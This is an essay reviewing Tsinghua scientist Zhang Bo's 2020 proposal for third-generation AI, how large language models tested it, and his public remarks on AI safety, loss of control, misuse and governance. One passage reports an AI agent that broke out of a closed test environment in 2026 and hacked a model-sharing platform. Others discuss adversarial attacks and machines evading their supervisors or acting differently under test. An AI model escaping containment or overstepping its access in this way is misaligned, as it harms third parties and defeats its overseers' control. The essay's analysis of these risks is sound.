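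Because this design is based on deep learning, it inherits the faults of deep learning, and the authors review several ways to repair them. To make a network easier to explain, the team added a training penalty for internal features that do not correspond to topics people can understand, alongside the usual penalty for wrong answers. The team extracted these topics from text accompanying the images.

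The team's best-known result on robustness is a program that cleans an image before the network classifies it. Ordinary cleaning programs remove most of the disturbance from the pixels, but what remains can grow as it passes through the network's layers. The team instead trained its program so that the upper layers would respond to the cleaned image as they did to the undisturbed original. The program won the defence contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2017, and another competition in Las Vegas in 2018. Such wins show only that a defence withstands the attacks entered in the competition. The team writes that most defences have no firm theory behind them and that later attacks soon broke many of them.

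Another repair uses Bayes' rule to bring in prior knowledge:

p(h | d) = α p(d | h) p(h)

The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing the data d depends on how well h predicts the data and on how probable h was beforehand, and α makes the probabilities add up to one. To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose the evidence in a photograph is nine times as likely if the photograph shows a dog as if it shows a mountain, but only 1 in 100 photographs in the collection shows a dog and the rest show mountains. Multiplying the two factors gives 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 for a dog and 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 for a mountain, so the probability of a dog is only about 8%. But if the network treats the evidence as 9,999 times as likely for a dog, the probability is 99%. Prior knowledge does little to correct the result when a network greatly overestimates the strength of its evidence, so Bayesian methods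 also try to estimate how uncertain the network is. Zhu had developed a version of the rule that can incorporate knowledge written as logical statements.

The results were weakest where the system had to combine text with images. The team built a program to answer textbook questions. One question was how many types of layers lie below the continental crust. It came with a diagram, a passage on plate tectonics, and 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers. The program converted everything to vectors, used keywords to find the relevant part of the diagram, and chose the answer with the closest vector. The authors write that performance on such multiple-choice questions was only slightly better than random guessing. They also say it is uncertain how much deep learning can improve with better algorithms.

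The third design combines the other two. It has separate spaces for sensory features, quasi-semantic vectors and symbols, and information passes in both directions between the senses and the symbols. The authors recommend it because both of the other designs might fail, so they think it best to pursue them together. This spreads the risk sensibly, but it is more a research strategy than a design. They describe no working system of this kind and do not explain how to resolve conflicts between the spaces.

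### The test of large language models

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, soon became a test of the proposal. Developers improved them mainly by using larger networks, more data and more computing power, without a separate store of symbols and rules.

The 2020 paper hardly discusses this possibility. It mentions networks with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, but only to describe a problem with them. When data are limited, many versions of a large network fit the training examples equally well but give different results on new ones. The English version appeared in 2023, but the newest of its 93 references is from 2021, and none is about large language models.

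Zhang was wrong about how close AI was to its limits. In the introduction to the 2020 interview, 周 reports Zhang's view that AI would find it hard to advance outside speech recognition, image recognition and the board game Go. In the interview, Zhang complained that a system trained to recognise animals had to start from scratch with other objects. A single large model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about pictures, including the kind of textbook questions that the team's program failed on. It works largely like the second design, representing words and images as vectors in one network. The authors were right that this design could lead to progress, but they expected the gains to come from added knowledge and better algorithms, and much of the gain came from scale.

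Zhang replies that large models already fit his proposal. According to 张, he told the pupils in Fuzhou in September 2026 that these models combine knowledge and data, and are not simply big data. The 2020 paper gives this some support, because it treats text as the usual form of human knowledge, and language models learn from text. But it also concludes that neural translation systems, which learn from text too, are impossible to explain, make serious mistakes and need added knowledge. If learning from text did not make those systems third-generation, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a language model.

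The reply has another problem. The authors defined third-generation AI by its results as well as its methods, and expected combining knowledge with data to make AI explainable and robust. If large models do combine the two but still lack these qualities, the combination is not enough to produce them.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI models still lack robustness and security, at least in part. dblp's list of Zhu's publications, *Jun Zhu 0001*, includes a 2025 paper with Su on the worst-case robustness of large language models and another, without Su, on attacks that breach the safeguards of image-processing models. The titles do not show how often such attacks succeed, but Zhu was clearly still working on the problem he had described in 2020.

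The neuroscientist Zhang Xu (张旭) has a similar complaint about reliability. In an interview by 冀 (2026), *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* ("Academician Zhang Xu: brain-inspired intelligence may reach ordinary homes within five years"), he said that brain-inspired systems are transparent and can avoid hallucination, a widely recognised fault in which conventional large models present false statements as fact. He gave no test results for the comparison, and he has an interest in it because he has helped to set up companies that develop brain-inspired systems.

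In *Machine Memory Intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe large models as the pinnacle of present AI but criticise their excessive use of data and computing power. They add that the models are prone to catastrophic forgetting, losing old abilities as they learn new ones. This is a milder form of the fault Zhang described in 2020, since one model can now do many tasks, but extending it without damage is still difficult.

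Some developers also now doubt that data alone will be enough. 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026) quotes Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese language-model company Zhipu, as saying that AI could once learn everything from data but now has to learn from people how to solve complex problems. This is close to Zhang's position, although learning from people need not involve symbols or rules. Zhu's 2026 publications include a paper on supplying language models with outside knowledge to answer questions about images, whose last author, Bo Zhang, is presumably his former adviser. They are therefore still working on adding knowledge, but to supplement large neural networks rather than replace them.

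In Fuzhou, Zhang also said that language models can talk but cannot act. He described two ways to change this, either by adding vision and action to a language model or by first learning a model of the world from video and then adding language and action. His remark applies best to robots, since language models already operate computer programs. Zhu's group is working on the problem, and its 2025 papers include one on Vidar, a video model for controlling two-armed robots.

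## What Zhang Bo has said about AI safety and governance

Zhang has warned publicly about the risks of AI since at least 2020, and his concerns grew out of the faults he saw in deep learning. Most of his warnings are short quotations in the press. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026), a blog essay in English, covers his views alongside those of two other senior researchers, Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) of the Beijing Academy of AI and Zhou Bowen (周伯文) of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The essay's translations are the main evidence for several of Zhang's remarks, some of which are undated.

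### Fragile algorithms and RealAI

In the 2020 interview with 周, Zhang called deep learning unsafe and easy to deceive or attack. *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say* (Cheng, 2021), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quotes him as calling existing algorithms "very fragile". He said they become hazardous when the real situation is very different from the one they trained on. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which may meet emergencies they cannot handle because training cannot simulate every possible situation. Attackers can exploit the same gaps, he said. He added that the technology was spreading to new uses faster than expected.

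His team's experiments with altered photographs support the basic claim. The example of the car is weaker evidence, because human drivers have not practised every emergency either. Safety depends on how often a system fails in unfamiliar conditions and whether it can recognise them in time to stop, and Zhang gave no figures.

Zhang also has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, a Beijing company with backing from Tsinghua that sells technology for protecting AI systems. Logogram points out that this gives him some incentive to stress safety and security. Cheng's article quotes both Zhang and RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, who called for more work on AI security, but doesn't mention any connection between them. It is unclear whether Zhang held his post at the company by then. His interest does little to weaken the claim about fragility, which rests on published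 experiments. It gives more reason for caution about his remedies, since a company like RealAI could sell testing and monitoring.

### Losing control of simple machines

Zhang made his best-known claim at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 10 November 2022, about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. He said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machine intelligence approached or surpassed human intelligence, but that they were losing control while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Translations differ in strength: in Logogram's version, people "have already lost control", while in *Experts*, a China Daily report (Cui 2022), they seem to have started to lose it.

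His examples involve harms that AI can cause without having aims of its own. Users can lose control of a program that generates text or images, and other people can manipulate it into producing biased or false information. Anyone who acts on that information may cause a disaster. A system under attack may behave destructively. He also mentioned deepfakes, realistic but fabricated images and videos, which he said had already had a huge effect on society.

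Whether people had "lost control" in 2022 therefore depends on what the phrase means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Zhang's university, notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything short of their chosen standard of control counts. Zhang's claim was true of practically every neural network if control means that a program always does what its user intends, but false if it means that people can still switch the program off. He was essentially repeating his 2021 point about fragile algorithms and extending it to programs that generate text and images. He was right that such faults can do harm long before machines become as intelligent as people, which is a good reason not to put off safety work until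 then.

Zhang has also said that people who want intelligent machines cannot make them obey completely and have to allow them some freedom and initiative, according to Logogram, which gives no date for the remark. The reasoning is presumably that a program following exact instructions can deal only with situations its programmer foresaw. To deal with others, it has to choose for itself, so its makers cannot know every choice in advance.

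This is a sound argument against complete control, but people can still keep a good deal of control. A chess program chooses moves that its programmers could not have predicted, but anyone can still end the game. Control is harder when a machine is free to choose its methods and learns that evading its supervisors helps it finish the task. Zhang's hope for third-generation AI is relevant because people could safely give a machine more freedom if they understood why it made its choices.

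Cui reports a similar remark from Wuzhen, that the AI *industry* should have the freedom and independence to develop well. Zhang may have made both points, or freedom for machines may have become freedom for companies in translation. The difference matters because the remark about machines is a claim about the nature of intelligence, while the one about the industry is advice to regulators.

### Deliberate and accidental misuse

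Around the time of the Wuzhen speech, Zhang distinguished two ways AI does harm. *Lànyòng* (滥用) is deliberate misuse, as when a criminal uses a deepfake to impersonate someone and steal money. *Wùyòng* (误用) is accidental misuse, in which the system causes harm that people did not intend.

Zhang wanted compulsory rules against deliberate misuse, enforced through law and public scrutiny. For accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through development to use, and plans for repairing the damage if something still goes wrong. The division makes sense because a law cannot deter an accident that nobody foresaw, and testing for hidden faults does not stop a criminal from using a system that works perfectly.

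He had drawn much the same distinction in 2020, when 周 asked him about connecting brains to computers. A chip implanted to restore a patient's sight might also change the patient's personality or behaviour, and Zhang thought researchers should guard against this unintended harm through self-discipline. He thought laws were needed to stop people from implanting chips to create soldiers with no fear of death. He compared the choice to nuclear energy, which can supply electricity or destroy humanity. By 2022 he was asking for supervision where he had earlier relied on self-discipline, which is a stricter position if the supervisor is not the developer.

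The distinction may also explain an odd sentence in Cheng's 2021 article, in which Zhang says that a self-driving system facing an emergency it cannot handle "will be misused". Nobody in the example misuses anything in the ordinary English sense, but the sentence makes sense if the Chinese word was *wùyòng*.

In 2023 Zhang called for thorough evaluations and predictions as part of designing autonomous systems. Logogram compares this with later rules in California and the European Union, which require developers of the most advanced models to state in writing which risks they will evaluate and how the results affect their safety measures. The EU's code of practice also asks companies to share forecasts of when their models will cross further risk thresholds. Zhang's proposal takes a similar general approach but is much less specific.

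The two categories overlap in practice. An attacker who tricks a fragile system acts deliberately but exploits a weakness the developer overlooked, so both remedies apply. Some harm fits neither category well. In 程 (2026), *专访张宏江* ("An interview with Zhang Hongjiang"), Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, names three dangers: bad people exploit a model, its designers build it with malicious intent, or a model built with good intentions does unexpected damage while carrying out a task. The last worries him most. His example is an OpenAI agent that broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is hard to call misuse of any kind, because the agent itself found the harmful method. It also shows that evaluation can be dangerous unless the testers can contain the system. Zhang Bo's demand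 for supervision of the whole process would at least cover the testing stage.

In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, although he considered deepfake fraud already a serious problem. Other scientists took the weapons risk more seriously. In 2024 Zhang Hongjiang, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and others signed a statement in Beijing that set five "red lines" for AI: helping to make weapons, copying or improving itself without human involvement, seeking power, carrying out cyberattacks, and deception.

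### Machines that surpass people

In 2020 Zhang thought robots ruling people was a distant worry and the risks of brain implants were much closer. But he has commented several times on machines more intelligent than people. Logogram quotes him as saying that people will lose control of such machines and should restrict and regulate them. He does not say in that remark when the restrictions should begin. If people will inevitably lose control once machines surpass them, rules that apply only from then on would come too late.

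Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram thinks he probably meant a combined ability to keep to long-term goals, understand its own situation, and plan strategically, rather than the ordinary English sense of having experiences, such as feeling pain. A machine with those three abilities could act independently of people and perhaps against them.

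This reading makes better sense of the warning, because a machine that felt pain could still be harmless, and a machine could injure people in pursuit of a goal without feeling anything. The choice of reading also matters in practice, since developers can test whether a system makes plans or behaves differently when it detects a test, but there is no agreed test for experience. In Cui's report, Zhang calls for precautions against "potentially sentient robots". That phrase suggests experience, but the words are the reporter's, so they do not settle the question.

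Zhang also speculated that fully aligning a large language model with human beings would require giving it "self-awareness" (自我意识), but he thought this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. This remark makes his view harder to interpret. If self-awareness is the same as subjective consciousness, complete alignment would create the quality he considers catastrophic, and if it is different, he needs to explain how.

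Logogram makes this kind of complaint in general terms about all three scientists, finding their views broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy or not fully thought through. The essay criticizes papers by Huang, Zhou and their co-authors in detail, but does not analyze any paper by Zhang as closely. The complaint still fits his remarks on consciousness and superintelligence, though it applies much less to his account of fragile algorithms, which proposes a clear mechanism and is supported by experiments.

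### International cooperation

Zhang first called for cooperation on AI in order to speed up progress. In 2020 he told 周 that the whole world had to unite to research AI because the research was extremely difficult and its results would affect everyone's life and work. He thought basic research especially needed a common effort.

In later remarks he linked cooperation to safety. Logogram quotes his hope that countries will work together so that technology serves human needs and AI benefits all of humanity. He also wanted global standards that would suit everyone's interests and allow for different views of ethics. However, standards acceptable to every moral tradition may be too general to settle a disputed case. Technical standards, such as those for testing a car's vision in fog, need less moral agreement and might be a more practical place to start.

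Tsinghua University lists Zhang as an academic member of its Institute for AI International Governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Carnegie adds that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for coordination, while continuing to invest heavily in AI.

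### Whether development comes first

In 2021 Zhang said that innovative development and safety governance were "equally important", because an AI industry with safety problems would not develop healthily. On 20 September 2026 a pupil at his old school in Fuzhou asked him how to balance governance and innovation. According to 张, Zhang answered that China must put development first. He said that the future world would be hard to govern if China did not master AI, and that AI could be governed only "if we master" it.

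The two statements were about different subjects. In 2021 Zhang was discussing how companies should build AI, and safety governance meant preventing fragile algorithms from doing harm. In 2026 he was discussing China's position in the world and its ability to influence AI governance. Someone can consistently believe that products must be safe and that a country without strong AI will have little say over the rules.

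The order of Zhang's argument had also changed. In 2026 he treated development as a condition for governance, whereas in 2021 he had treated safety as a condition for healthy development. If a Chinese company had a powerful new model that still failed unpredictably, the 2021 argument would be a reason to delay its release, and the 2026 argument would be a reason to press on. Most likely he shifted his emphasis because he was answering a different question. A local reporter's summary of a few sentences is too little evidence that he has given up his earlier view. He also did not welcome every kind of development. He warned the pupils that investors' money could create a bubble and that companies should not just build robots that turn somersaults for show.

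His argument has some merit, because a country needs people who understand advanced AI before it can test and regulate it well. But a country with that knowledge may not use it for safety. Every other country can make the same argument for putting its own development first, and if they all do, the race speeds up. Zhang Hongjiang drew the opposite conclusion later the same month. He accepted that if one country stopped, another would catch up, and for that reason wanted international coordination and oversight. He thought national interests should give way when humanity's survival is at risk.

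### How to read his public statements

Logogram warns that prudent speakers in China avoid publicly contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Zhang's 2021 statement fit the official position. A month earlier, China's leaders had called for faster progress in science and technology and warned of the risks.

His 2026 answer fits the official wording less closely. In July, the state news agency Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control") reported that President Xi Jinping wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. The commentary gave development and safety equal weight, whereas Zhang put development first two months later. The subheading in 张's report adds that governance is the "safety bottom line", which is closer to the official position, but the reporter does not attribute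 those words to Zhang.

His views were still well within the bounds of acceptable opinion. In October the scientist and educator Gong Ke (龚克) made a similar case in an interview for the news outlet Caixin (徐 2026, *对话龚克*, "A conversation with Gong Ke"). Gong said that failing to develop AI was the greatest danger, but he also insisted that development and safety belong together and wanted engineers to build ethical rules into their designs.

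Translation is also difficult because the Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against attack. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against the growing belief among Western researchers and developers that China shares their view of AI safety. When Zhang spoke of safety in 2021, he mostly meant reliability and resistance to attack. His remarks about machines surpassing people show that he has considered larger dangers too, but he does not always use the word to refer to human survival.

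Logogram nevertheless gives several reasons to take such statements seriously. Chinese experts have considerable freedom to comment on their own field when the leadership has not settled on a position, so what they choose to discuss partly indicates what they think. Their opinions also help shape how the Chinese public sees AI. The essay concedes that some experts may talk about safety mainly to look farsighted, especially if their interest is recent and thin. By that standard, Zhang's interest is more likely to be sincere, since he was discussing these risks in 2020 and his team had worked on them for years.

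Logogram also thinks the statements are unlikely to be mainly a show for foreigners, because most of the essay's sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to Chinese audiences. This argument is weaker for Zhang's remarks of 2021 and 2022, because China Daily published them in English and he made the 2022 remarks at an international conference. It is strongest for his remarks to the pupils in Fuzhou, where he gave development priority over governance.
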